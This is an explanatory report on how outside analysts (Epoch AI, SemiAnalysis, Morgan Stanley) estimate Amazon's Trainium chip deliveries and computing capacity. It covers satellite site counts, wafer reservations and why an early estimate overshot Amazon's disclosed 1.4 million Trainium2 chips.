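# Outside estimates of Amazon's Trainium chip shipments and AI compute capacity

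## What is being counted, and why must outsiders estimate it?

Trainium is Amazon's family of chips for training and running AI models. Annapurna Labs, a chip company that Amazon bought in 2015, designs the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Amazon installs them in the data centres of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), where customers rent time on them and Amazon runs some of its own products. So far nobody outside Amazon has been able to buy the chips.

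Most published estimates concern Trainium2, which launched in late 2024. Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, and Trainium4 should follow within months of the end of November 2026, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Amazon's older chips are the first Trainium and the Inferentia line, which was meant for running trained models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that these older chips have only about 30% of Trainium2's rated speed, so even a large error in their number changes the total little. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes a new variant, Trainium3SR, which Amazon built for fast responses.

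The main outside user is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude runs on more than one million Trainium2 chips, according to Schultz's article on Amazon's website, *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*. Much of the Trainium2 fleet is in Project Rainier, a group of large data centres that Amazon filled with the chips for Anthropic. The largest is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Anthropic has also committed to using up to five gigawatts of present and future Trainium capacity, and OpenAI has signed up for two gigawatts starting in 2027. (The size of AI data centres is commonly measured by the electrical power they can draw.) Anthropic also rents other companies' chips, so a Trainium count covers only part of its computing power.

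Amazon rarely says how many Trainium chips it has, though in February 2026 it gave a figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. More typically, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). That is about 6,200 chips a day, or 2.25 million a year. But Amazon also installs large numbers of Nvidia chips, and Jassy did not split the total by type, so this figure is only an upper limit on the rate for Trainium.

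### Why revenue does not yield a count

Outsiders can estimate Nvidia's chip sales from its revenue, because Nvidia reports each quarter what it earned from AI computing hardware. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, using remarks from earnings calls, and then divides each share by an average price estimated from press and analyst reports. The results were fairly close to the totals through October 2025 given by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Epoch's model had 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips against Huang's 4 million, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation against his 3 million.

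Google is a harder case, since through 2025 it kept its AI chips, the TPUs, for its own data centres. However, it buys them from Broadcom, which publishes its AI semiconductor revenue. That revenue was about $20 billion in Broadcom's 2025 fiscal year. Roughly 65% of it came from custom AI chips, and Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion to Google. To estimate the price of a chip, Epoch adds up the cost of silicon, memory and packaging and applies Broadcom's gross margin of about 60%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. Dividing Google's spending by the price gives the number of chips. Each step adds error, but the estimate starts from actual sales between two companies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also gives quarterly figures, and puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

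Trainium chip sales don't appear in any company's published revenue because Annapurna, which designs the chips, belongs to Amazon and supplies AWS. Amazon does use two outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, but Epoch AI notes that they reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU, and it doesn't base its count on their accounts. Nvidia's balance sheet gives a clue to how many chips it has made but not yet sold, but Amazon's doesn't help in the same way because, according to Epoch AI, its partners hold the finished Trainium stock.

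On the earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Jassy said that the annual revenue run rate of Amazon's chip business, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $25 billion. Dividing this sum by a price per chip would not give a count of Trainium chips, because the sum covers more than Trainium. Schultz explains that it also includes Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and that both families rely on Nitro, another set of chips for networking, storage and security. Graviton's contribution is not small, since 98% of the thousand largest customers of AWS's main computing service use it.

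A little algebra shows how much is missing. Let R be the run rate, s the share of it that comes from Trainium, and p the revenue that one Trainium chip brings in per year. The number of chips earning that revenue is then

N = s × R ÷ p

and Amazon publishes neither s nor p. Take R as $25 billion. A share of 40% and yearly revenue of $10,000 per chip would give 1 million chips, while a share of 80% and $5,000 per chip would give 4 million. Those inputs are invented for illustration, but nothing in the run rate itself helps to choose between them. Even with both numbers in hand, the result would be a stock of chips in service and not a year's shipments, because a rented chip earns money again every year. It is also unclear how the sum treats the Trainium chips behind Amazon's own services, such as Bedrock, through which AWS customers use AI models.

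Dollar figures for the chip business also depend on the accounting convention. Earlier in 2026 Jassy said that the business would probably bring in $50 billion a year if Amazon sold its chips, with AWS among the buyers, according to TechSpot. That is twice the run rate he announced in the summer, for much the same hardware. There is also no market price for outsiders to use instead. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has estimated that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. It puts a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000, in a comparison with Nvidia's GB200 that TechSpot reports. A newer chip should cost more, but a gap that wide suggests that the two estimates measure different things, perhaps production cost for the Trainium2 and the price of a chip within a complete system for the Trainium3.

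This may partly change. In the summer of 2026 Jassy indicated for the first time that Amazon might sell Trainium to data centres it does not operate (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). He confirmed the plan in October, and Amazon intends to start shipping in late 2027, at first as ready-to-use systems. If it then reports those sales separately, outsiders will be able to divide revenue by price as they do for Nvidia, but only for the chips Amazon sells this way.

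### Who makes the estimates

Without a revenue line for the chips, estimators work from the factory capacity Amazon books and the data centres it fills. Three organisations supply most of the public figures.

The stated purpose of Epoch AI's free *AI Chip Sales* database is to help people understand AI progress and its effects on society, not to guide investors. Epoch AI names researchers and policymakers among its intended readers. Its related work on chip components also helps analyze export policy questions, such as whether selling Nvidia chips to China would leave less factory capacity for American buyers.

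SemiAnalysis sells detailed market models to subscribers and publishes some of its research openly. AI laboratories and the capacity planners of large cloud companies use its benchmark data, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes that SemiAnalysis' open research includes the quarter-to-quarter growth of Trainium production but not the absolute number of chips.

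Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, forecasts chip production for clients who trade shares in the companies involved. Its Trainium forecast is based on how much of TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging (known as CoWoS) Amazon has reserved.

The estimates from Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and Morgan Stanley are not independent. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's growth curve to spread its Trainium total over time and cites Morgan Stanley's forecast as a check, so its agreement with either of them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Epoch AI says it is less confident about Trainium than about any other chip in its database.

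### Produced, delivered, operational

Two estimates of the number of Trainium chips can differ and both be right, because they may cover chips at different stages. A chip is *produced* once the factory has packaged it, *delivered* once Amazon has received it, and *operational* once it runs in a data centre.

The packaging step joins the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, to stacks of fast memory. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships, with a plausible range of six to ten, and that the logic die is ready about ten weeks before shipment, with a range of eight to fourteen. These lags are approximate, and a shorter guide to the same data uses twelve weeks for the die. An estimate that starts from packaging capacity, like Morgan Stanley's, therefore runs around two months ahead of deliveries.

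While production is growing, a two-month lag involves a lot of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received roughly 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025, or 25,000 a week. At that rate, an eight-week lag leaves 200,000 chips in the pipeline, one seventh of the 1.4 million Amazon announced in February 2026.

The time between delivery and operation varies. Amazon has to mount the chips in servers, connect the racks and have power and cooling ready at the site, and a late substation can leave chips idle for months after they arrive. Epoch AI tries to count delivered chips for every designer because its Nvidia and Google figures come closest to that stage. Satellite images of data centres and their cooling equipment are better evidence of what could be operational. Only operational chips matter for estimating what Anthropic can train on today, but deliveries are a better guide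 to what it will have next spring.

### From chips to computing power

A chip count alone is a poor measure of computing power, because a Trainium3 does about twice the work of a Trainium2. Estimators therefore convert their counts into H100-equivalents, written H100e, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion takes each chip's rated peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format that AI companies now use widely for both training and running models:

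H100e = number of chips × (rated 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The divisor is the H100's rating as listed in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. This is a "dense" rating, meaning the chip carries out every multiplication. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed that relies on skipping zeros, and mixing the two would make the comparison misleading.

Amazon rates Trainium2 at about 1,300 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which is 0.66 times the H100's 1,979 trillion, so one million Trainium2 chips equal 660,000 H100e. Trainium3 is rated at about 2,520 trillion, or 1.27 H100e per chip. Amazon's comparison of whole systems offers a rough check. According to Schultz, a 144-chip Trainium3 UltraServer has up to 4.4 times the computing performance of its 64-chip Trainium2 predecessor. Each Trainium3 chip therefore has up to 4.4 × 64 ÷ 144, or 1.96, times the performance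 of a Trainium2, and 1.96 × 0.66 is 1.29 H100e.

| Chip | Rated dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip | H100e per million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 1,000,000 |
| Trainium2 | about 1,300 | 0.66 | 660,000 |
| Trainium3 | about 2,520 | 1.27 | 1,270,000 |

An estimator who gets the total number of Trainium chips right but misjudges the mix of generations could still be off by nearly a factor of two in computing power. This risk was small when almost the whole fleet was Trainium2, but it grows as Trainium3 arrives.

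Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy. It leaves out how much memory a chip has, how quickly the chip can read that memory, and how well chips exchange data with one another. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. The omissions matter more for inference, the running of a finished model, because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new word or word fragment and can spend much of its time waiting for them. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

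A chip's paper rating also leaves out software, which for Trainium is perhaps the larger omission. Most AI code was developed on Nvidia hardware. At launch Trainium3 supported only the low-level settings that expert engineers at Amazon and Anthropic want, and the setting that most researchers prefer was not due until mid-2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*. Reactor, a start-up that began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026, needed a couple of months, help from Amazon staff and many AI agents to get it running. TechSpot reports that Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia chips. Anthropic can afford engineers who tune their code for the last few per cent of a chip's speed, so it probably gets closer to the rated performance than a customer like Reactor does.

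## How many Trainium2 chips does Amazon have?

Amazon says it had about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Until that figure appeared, the leading outside estimate was almost twice as high.

Epoch AI released that estimate on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI first put Trainium2 deliveries over 2024 and 2025 at 2.5 million. It gave 90% intervals for its Nvidia and Google figures, but for Trainium2 it said only that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon (2026) announced in its fourth-quarter results that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI lowered its total to about 1.4 million on 23 March, according to its *Changelog*.

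The January figure was therefore too high by a factor of 1.8. Epoch had inferred it from Project Rainier, whose buildings are visible in satellite images, and from assumptions about what share of Amazon's Trainium2 chips are there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data now uses Amazon's number as the main evidence. But Epoch still publishes a version of the data-centre calculation, so readers can look for the mistake.

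### Counting chips from satellite images

Satellite images don't show chips, but they usually show cooling equipment, which has to carry away about as much heat as the computers draw in electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres gives this formula:

power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

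The formula doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. They are air-cooled and have the same design as AWS's ordinary cloud data centres from five years earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence*. Epoch therefore counts the buildings and needs another way to work out what each one holds.

For New Carlisle, Epoch's figures come to about 57 megawatts of computing equipment per building. A Trainium2 is rated at 500 watts, and Epoch multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network:

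57,000,000 watts ÷ (500 watts × 1.74) ≈ 65,000 chips per building

At about 65,000 chips each, seven buildings would hold a little over 455,000 chips. In October 2025 the chief executive of AWS said in an interview that about 500,000 were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses this remark to confirm that buildings 1 to 7 were operational, although it is nearly 10% above the calculated number. SemiAnalysis expected the largest campus to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips, which is close to what sixteen buildings would hold at 65,000 each.

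It is harder to tell when a building starts operating, so Epoch looks for finished roofs, backup generators and roof chimneys, and compares the time since the roof went on with the time earlier buildings took to start operating. By 23 December 2025, the roofs of buildings 8 to 11 had been complete for over seven months and their generators looked finished, so Epoch counted them as operational. This brought its estimate to eleven operational buildings with about 714,000 chips. Amazon had not confirmed that these four buildings were running.

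Epoch found the second site, in Canton, Mississippi, after *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in the area. It recognised the buildings because they looked like those in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists five operational buildings, each with the same power as those at New Carlisle, which implies about 320,000 chips. All five had cooling and generators in place by October 2025. However, Amazon has confirmed using Trainium2 only at New Carlisle, and Epoch marks Anthropic as a "speculative" user of the Mississippi site.

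Epoch generally expects its data centre estimates to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value 80% of the time. At 90%, the factor is about 1.7, which gives a range of roughly 190,000 to 540,000 chips for Mississippi. New Carlisle has a tighter range, 500,000 to 1 million, because Amazon has commented on it. The upper end seems to come from a plan for a million chips by the end of 2025, but that was the total AWS expected Anthropic to be using, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*, not a target for New Carlisle. Both site counts assume about 65,000 chips per building, so an error in that number would skew them in the same direction.

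### From two sites to the whole fleet

Together the two sites give 1.034 million chips. To get from there to Amazon's total, Epoch divides by two shares:

total = chips at the two sites ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

Epoch puts Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips at 70 to 85%. The upper limit is based on a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025 was about 15% of its year-end capacity. Most of that early capacity predated these two campuses.

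Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips is a rougher guess, at 60 to 90%. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic is the only large outside user and that its needs are well above Amazon's own. Revenue growth also suggests that Anthropic's share is high. Jassy told investors in October 2025 that the Trainium2 business had grown 150% in a quarter, according to TrendForce's *AWS's Trainium3 Reportedly Draws Interest from Large, Mid-Sized Clients, Ramping Early '26*. That means 60% of the quarter's revenue was new, and Rainier had just come online. But revenue only reflects the chips that customers rent, so it doesn't show how many more Amazon keeps for its own services.

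The midpoints of the two ranges are 77.5% and 75%, which multiply to 58%. Dividing 1.034 million by 0.58 gives about 1.8 million chips. Epoch runs a simulation over the full ranges and gets 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The simulation probably comes out higher because a share below the midpoint raises the total by more than a share equally far above it lowers the total.

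Amazon's figure of 1.4 million lies inside that interval, but this is weak support for the model because Epoch already knew the figure when it published this version. The January estimate doesn't fit the model's current inputs. If there were 2.5 million chips in total, the two sites would have held 41% of them, but the lowest shares Epoch now allows multiply to 42%. Epoch must have used lower shares or higher site counts in January, and it hasn't explained what changed.

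### Where the error lay

If Epoch's counts for the two sites and Amazon's total are right, Rainier held 1.034 million of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, or 74%. This fits Epoch's assumptions only if both shares were near the top of their ranges, for example 85% and 87%. Alternatively, the sites may have held fewer chips than Epoch estimated. At the midpoint shares, a total of 1.4 million chips implies about 814,000 at the two sites, roughly a fifth less than Epoch's count.

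| Assumption about the end of 2025 | Chips at the two sites | Share of 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's site counts are right | 1,034,000 | 74% |
| Seven Indiana buildings held a full 500,000, and the others held as many each | 1,143,000 | 82% |
| Indiana buildings 8 to 11 were not yet running | 774,000 | 55% |
| Epoch's shares are right at their midpoints | 814,000 | 58% |

Judging by the table, the number of chips per building probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because raising it to match the AWS chief executive's remark makes the discrepancy worse. The starting date of four buildings could account for all of it.

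Two other signs suggest that Epoch dated the buildings too early. First, its site model puts about 750,000 Trainium2 chips at the two campuses by the middle of 2025, while its delivery estimates, now scaled to Amazon's figure, reach only about 760,000 for the whole company by then. If both were right, almost every Trainium2 delivered by that point would have been running in Indiana or Mississippi, leaving no time for installation and almost no chips for Anthropic's older capacity or Amazon's own services. Second, Epoch now assumes longer delays. It counted the first buildings at both sites as operational about five months after their roofs were complete, but it allows nine months for the next two in Mississippi.

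Amazon's description of Rainier also fits a smaller count. In its February results, Amazon said the project had "500,000+" Trainium2 chips, about the same as in October. Epoch points out that Amazon often uses the name for New Carlisle alone, so the number may leave out Mississippi, but Epoch estimated that New Carlisle alone had 714,000 chips running by then. The number may also have been out of date.

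Disclosures by Amazon and Anthropic about Claude give some support to both explanations. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Claude was already running on a million Trainium2 chips in late October 2025. Epoch's revised estimates imply that Amazon had received about 1.15 million by then, which would give Anthropic around 87% of them, near the top of Epoch's range. But if Anthropic had only slightly more than a million at the end of the year and 70 to 85% of them were in Rainier, the project held around 700,000 to 850,000, well short of 1.034 million. A person familiar with the project also told Albergotti that Rainier has a third location, in Pennsylvania, which Epoch's calculation leaves out. Any chips there would mean fewer in the other two states, even further below Epoch's counts.

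Epoch probably put Anthropic's share somewhat too low and counted some buildings before their chips were running. The first mistake matters more for the method. Epoch had described the data centres as a robust floor on the number of chips, and that was correct, since 1.034 million is below 1.4 million. The estimate of the total went wrong because Epoch divided this floor by two poorly known shares.

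### What "landed" means

Jassy told investors on the same day that Amazon had "landed over 1.4 million Trainium 2 chips", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. So 1.4 million is a lower limit, and Epoch reasons that the total was below 1.5 million, since Amazon would otherwise have used the larger number.

"Landed" could mean delivered or already operational. Epoch thinks the words "fully subscribed" hint at the second meaning, because customers use the chips they subscribe to. Amazon's later usage suggests the first. In its April 2026 results, Amazon counted the AI chips it had "landed" over the past year and, in the same sentence, mentioned Nvidia chips still "to be deployed", as if these were separate steps. In early December 2025, Jassy had also written that Trainium2 had "1M+ chips in production", probably meaning chips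 in use, a remark quoted in *Andy Jassy says Amazon's Nvidia competitor chip is already a multibillion-dollar business*. Epoch's delivery rates would add only about 250,000 chips between then and the February announcement. The jump from "1M+" to "over 1.4 million" is therefore easier to explain if the second figure includes chips waiting for installation, though "1M+" could also have been a loose way of saying 1.15 million.

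The date the number refers to is also uncertain, but Amazon gave it outside the quarterly accounts, so it presumably describes 5 February rather than 31 December. At 30,000 chips a week, roughly Epoch's rate for early 2026, those five weeks add about 150,000 chips. If Amazon was counting deliveries, the year-end total would have been closer to 1.25 million. If it was counting operational chips, more than 1.4 million had been delivered by early February, which partly offsets the 150,000 added after year-end. Epoch keeps 1.4 million as its estimate of deliveries by the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way.

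Amazon's written results and Jassy's remarks to investors both tie the 1.4 million figure to Trainium2 alone. *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*, daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch article, instead gives it as the number of chips deployed across all three generations of Trainium. That would mean fewer than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, perhaps 1.2 million if the older generation numbered about 200,000. Amazon's own statements are better evidence, so the article's version is most likely a mistake.

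### Deliveries by quarter

In the SemiAnalysis chart that Epoch uses to spread its total over time, Amazon's suppliers made about four times as many Trainium2 chips in 2025 as in 2024, which puts a fifth of the total, or about 300,000, in 2024. The first half of 2025 accounted for 40 to 45% of that year's production. Epoch doesn't trust the chart's individual quarters and assumes steady growth instead. If deliveries grow by a factor g each quarter, the second half of the year is g² times the first, so

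first-half share = 1 ÷ (1 + g²)

A 45% share corresponds to growth of about 11% a quarter, and a 40% share to about 22%. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its related dataset on chip components (wafers, packaging and memory), the quarterly numbers grow by roughly 17%.

| Period | January 2026 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500,000 | about 300,000 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 425,000 | 210,000 |
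| Second quarter of 2025 | 425,000 | 250,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 575,000 | 290,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 575,000 | 335,000 |
| Total | 2,500,000 | about 1,385,000 |

The correction changed the scale of the series much more than its distribution over time. In both versions, 2024 accounts for roughly a fifth of the total, and the first half of 2025 accounts for a little over 40% of that year's figure.

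Epoch extrapolates about 390,000 chips for the first quarter of 2026, plus or minus 30% (273,000 to 507,000). It needed this number to work out how much packaging and memory these chips had already used in late 2025. Two ways of extending the 2025 trend gave about the same result, as did a comparison with Amazon's planned $200 billion in capital investment for 2026. For simplicity, Epoch treats all of these chips as Trainium2, although Trainium3 production had already begun.

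### Later disclosures and Trainium3

Amazon's results of 29 April 2026 provide a check on Epoch's revised series, because Epoch did not use them to build it. Amazon reported that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous twelve months and that more than half were Trainium, which means at least 1.05 million Trainium chips across all generations. Epoch's estimates for the four quarters from April 2025 to March 2026 add up to 1.265 million, or 60% of 2.1 million, which is consistent with Amazon's figures.

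The January series would have failed this test. It estimated that 1.575 million Trainium2 chips arrived in the last three quarters of 2025. Another quarter at the same pace would bring the twelve-month total to 2.15 million, about as many as all the AI chips Amazon received, leaving no room for Nvidia's. Outsiders could therefore have seen by the end of April that the January estimate was much too high, even if Amazon had never announced the 1.4 million.

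Trainium deliveries probably didn't keep growing by 17% a quarter for long in 2026. If they had done so through the third quarter, they would have reached about 530,000 chips a quarter, or 2.1 million a year. That is nearly as many as all the AI chips Amazon was installing, including Nvidia's, which were about 2.25 million a year based on Jassy's October remark. Slower growth in the number of Trainium chips would not be surprising, since each Trainium3 does the work of two older chips.

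Nobody outside Amazon has a good count of Trainium3 chips. In February 2026, Amazon said the chip was running customers' workloads and that the company expected nearly all the supply to be committed by the middle of the year, but it didn't say how many chips there were. Epoch left Trainium3 out of its chip sales estimates at that point, acknowledging that this might undercount Amazon's chips, and still had not added it by mid-2026.

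Epoch's data-centre figures seem to include some Trainium3 chips. In October 2026 it added buildings 17 and 18 at New Carlisle, listing them at 132,000 H100e and 127 megawatts. That is nearly 40% more computing power per megawatt than in the first sixteen buildings, and about the same as Epoch projects for buildings 19 to 32, which it expects to hold Trainium3. At 1.27 H100e per chip, the two new buildings would contain about 104,000 Trainium3 chips, although Epoch's summary of the site still lists only Trainium2.

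## What do supply-chain analysts say about Trainium production?

Morgan Stanley expects Amazon's suppliers to produce about 1.7 million Trainium3 chips in 2026, more than in the whole Trainium2 fleet Amazon announced in February. The forecast starts from booked factory capacity, so it doesn't depend on satellite images.

### From wafers to chips

The dies and memory stacks in a CoWoS package sit on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring. Many interposers fit on one 300-millimetre wafer. Nearly all high-end AI chips need this kind of packaging, so chip designers reserve wafers well ahead, and analysts ask companies in the supply chain how many each designer has reserved. In *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley note from May 2026, Chan, Yen and colleagues describe their sources only as "Asian supply chain checks".

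Epoch AI publishes a formula for the number of wafers that a given number of chips requires. Turned around, it gives the number of chips:

chips = wafers × chips per wafer × packaging yield

The yield is the share of packages that work, which Epoch AI puts at 95 to 99% for Trainium. Chan and colleagues estimate that Amazon's chips have 100,000 wafers in 2026, of which 70,000 are at TSMC and 30,000 at ASE, another Taiwanese packaging company. They fit 17 Trainium3 chips on a wafer. With a yield of 97%, the result is

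100,000 × 17 × 0.97 ≈ 1.65 million chips

Morgan Stanley estimates 1.7 million chips, without a separate term for yield. Applying Epoch's range of yields gives 1.62 to 1.68 million. Those yields are for CoWoS-S, which uses a silicon interposer, whereas SemiAnalysis reports that Trainium uses CoWoS-R, which has an organic one. Trainium's yield may therefore be different, but it would have to be much lower to change the total substantially.

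The number of chips per wafer is a bigger source of error. A Trainium3 has two logic dies of about 700 square millimetres each and four memory stacks. Using Epoch's figure of 11 by 11 millimetres per stack, the total area is 1,884 square millimetres. Google's TPU v7 has equally large dies but eight stacks, for a total of 2,368 square millimetres. Chan and colleagues fit 16 TPU v7s on a wafer, but only 17 Trainium3s. If Trainium3 used the wafer as efficiently as TPU v7, about 20 would fit, and the same reservation would give 2 million chips. The lower number may be justified, because each Trainium package consists of two separate assemblies, which could take up extra room. Morgan Stanley doesn't show how it arrived at 17.

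A reservation is also only an upper limit on production. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips used 98 to 99% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity around the start of 2025, but only 83 to 86% from the second quarter on. Designers use everything they reserve when packaging is the bottleneck, but some reserved wafers may go unused when something else is scarcer, such as TSMC's production lines for the logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, a paid product, therefore lists both the number of each chip that capacity orders would allow and the number actually shipped.

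### How the forecast for 2025 held up

In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 and about 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's revised estimate of 1.085 million Trainium2 deliveries in 2025 appears to match the Trainium2 forecast almost exactly.

However, Morgan Stanley counts chips at packaging and Epoch at delivery. To convert between them, Epoch AI assumes that two thirds of each quarter's deliveries entered packaging in the previous quarter. The number of chips that entered packaging in 2025 is then

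⅓ × 210,000 + 250,000 + 290,000 + 335,000 + ⅔ × 390,000 = 1,205,000

where the last term comes from Epoch's extrapolation for early 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecast for both generations together was 1.28 million, about 6% higher. It was probably wrong about the split, because Trainium3 servers were only entering volume production in June 2026, as reported by Lee (2026), in *AWS Trainium 3 ramp set to boost Taiwan suppliers*.

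The bank's later wafer figures lead to a similar total. For 2025, Chan and colleagues list 60,000 wafers for Annapurna, 15,000 for Marvell and 5,000 for Amazon's chips from Alchip. Marvell has other customers, so Trainium's share was between 60,000 and 80,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis says the two generations have the same package layout, so 17 chips per wafer should hold for Trainium2 as well. That gives 0.99 to 1.32 million chips.

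These wafer figures are hard to reconcile with Epoch's January 2026 estimate that 2 million chips were delivered in 2025, which would have needed about 121,000 wafers. Morgan Stanley's forecast, though eleven months older, turned out to be much closer than the estimate from data centres.

Still, this is a single success, and Morgan Stanley revises its numbers often. It published six notes on the AI supply chain between December 2025 and early May 2026, and Epoch cites only one of its forecasts for 2025. In February 2025 the bank also estimated that Trainium sales would grow 216% to $3.6 billion, a figure the investment firm BOND reproduced. Dividing that by 1.28 million chips gives about $2,800 each, less than the $4,000 SemiAnalysis thinks a Trainium2 costs Amazon. The $3.6 billion may therefore be rental income, so it doesn't provide a second test.

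### Forecasts for 2026 to 2028

In December 2026, Morgan Stanley lowered its forecast for 2027, according to *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The article is a secondhand account on a small news site, but its figure for 2026 matches the bank's own note from May.

| Date of forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 1.7 million Trainium3 | a little Trainium4 possible | no figure |
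| August 2026 | 1.7 million Trainium3 | 2.38 million Trainium3 and 150,000 Trainium4 | 2 million Trainium4 |
| December 2026 | 1.7 million Trainium3 | 2 million Trainium3 | 2.5 million Trainium4 |

At 1.27 H100e per chip, the 1.7 million Trainium3 chips forecast for 2026 would equal about 2.2 million H100e. That is more than twice the computing power of the entire Trainium2 fleet, whose 1.4 million chips equal 0.9 million H100e. The cut of 380,000 chips for 2027 removes about 480,000 H100e, or about half the Trainium2 fleet's computing power.

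Morgan Stanley attributes the cut to shortages of components, data-centre infrastructure and capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Google also use. SemiAnalysis had warned in December 2025 that defects on the version of the process used for Trainium3 were falling more slowly than expected. Amazon still plans to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027, which requires producing some that year, so either the early volume is too small for Morgan Stanley to list or the bank expects a delay.

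SemiAnalysis also lowered its forecasts for AI chips, but for different reasons. On 13 November, eleven days after the previous release of its model, it cut expected spending on them by 19% for 2027 and 41% for 2029, but left 2026 almost unchanged (456X Semi-AI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*). It cited slower revenue growth at AI companies, more cautious investors and data-centre delays following the US midterm elections. Most of the cut fell on Nvidia, and little on Trainium. SemiAnalysis is more worried about who will pay for AI chips in general, while the other firm thinks Amazon can't get enough chips made. Both agree that 2026 is much more certain than the years after it.

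### How many of the 2026 chips will arrive in 2026?

Shipments have probably not reached the full 1.7 million. Lee expected shipments of Trainium3 servers to keep growing into early 2027. In July, AWS told suppliers that it would raise third-quarter shipments by 20 to 30%, according to DIGITIMES's *（獨家）AWS上修ASIC伺服器出貨量 台系供應鏈驚喜* (2026). Alchip expected about 80% of its 2026 revenue to come in the second half of the year, when Trainium3 orders were strong, according to 三立新聞網's *慘遭誤殺？* (2026).

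If packaging followed the same pattern as Alchip's revenue, 1.36 million chips would be packaged in the second half, or about 52,000 a week. With an eight-week lag, roughly 420,000 of them would still be on their way at the end of December, and Amazon would have received about 1.3 million.

The installation rate Jassy gave in October, about 43,000 AI chips a week including Nvidia's, also suggests a lag. Even if suppliers spread production of the 1.7 million Trainium3 chips evenly over the year, they would make 33,000 a week. If Amazon installed them as they were made, only 10,000 of its weekly installations would be other chips. Trainium's share would then be about three quarters, compared with roughly 60% in the year to April by Epoch's count. Either many Trainium3 chips were still waiting to be installed in October or Morgan Stanley's forecast is too high.

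In the May note, Chan and colleagues also say they believe all production of the older chip, Trainium2, finished in 2025. By Epoch's timing, about 260,000 chips that entered packaging before the end of that year were delivered in early 2026. If these were all Trainium2, the final fleet is around 1.65 million chips, somewhat more than Amazon has announced.

### Is Alchip the only supplier of Trainium3?

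In July 2025, Morgan Stanley thought Alchip had probably become the sole supplier of Trainium3, according to a summary on LunarCrush, a site that tracks social media. A few months later, TrendForce described the chip as a joint development with Alchip and Marvell. But Morgan Stanley's latest forecast has Alchip helping to produce only 330,000, or about a fifth, of the 1.7 million chips in 2026.

SemiAnalysis offers an explanation for how Alchip can be the main design partner for all Trainium3 chips while supplying only a minority of them. Marvell, which had designed Trainium2, proposed a version of Trainium3 but lost to Alchip, which did the physical design. Amazon had the chip made from two sets of masks, the templates for printing circuits onto silicon. Alchip owns one set and buys the components for those chips from TSMC. Annapurna owns the other set, which is used to make most of the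 chips, and buys the components for them directly.

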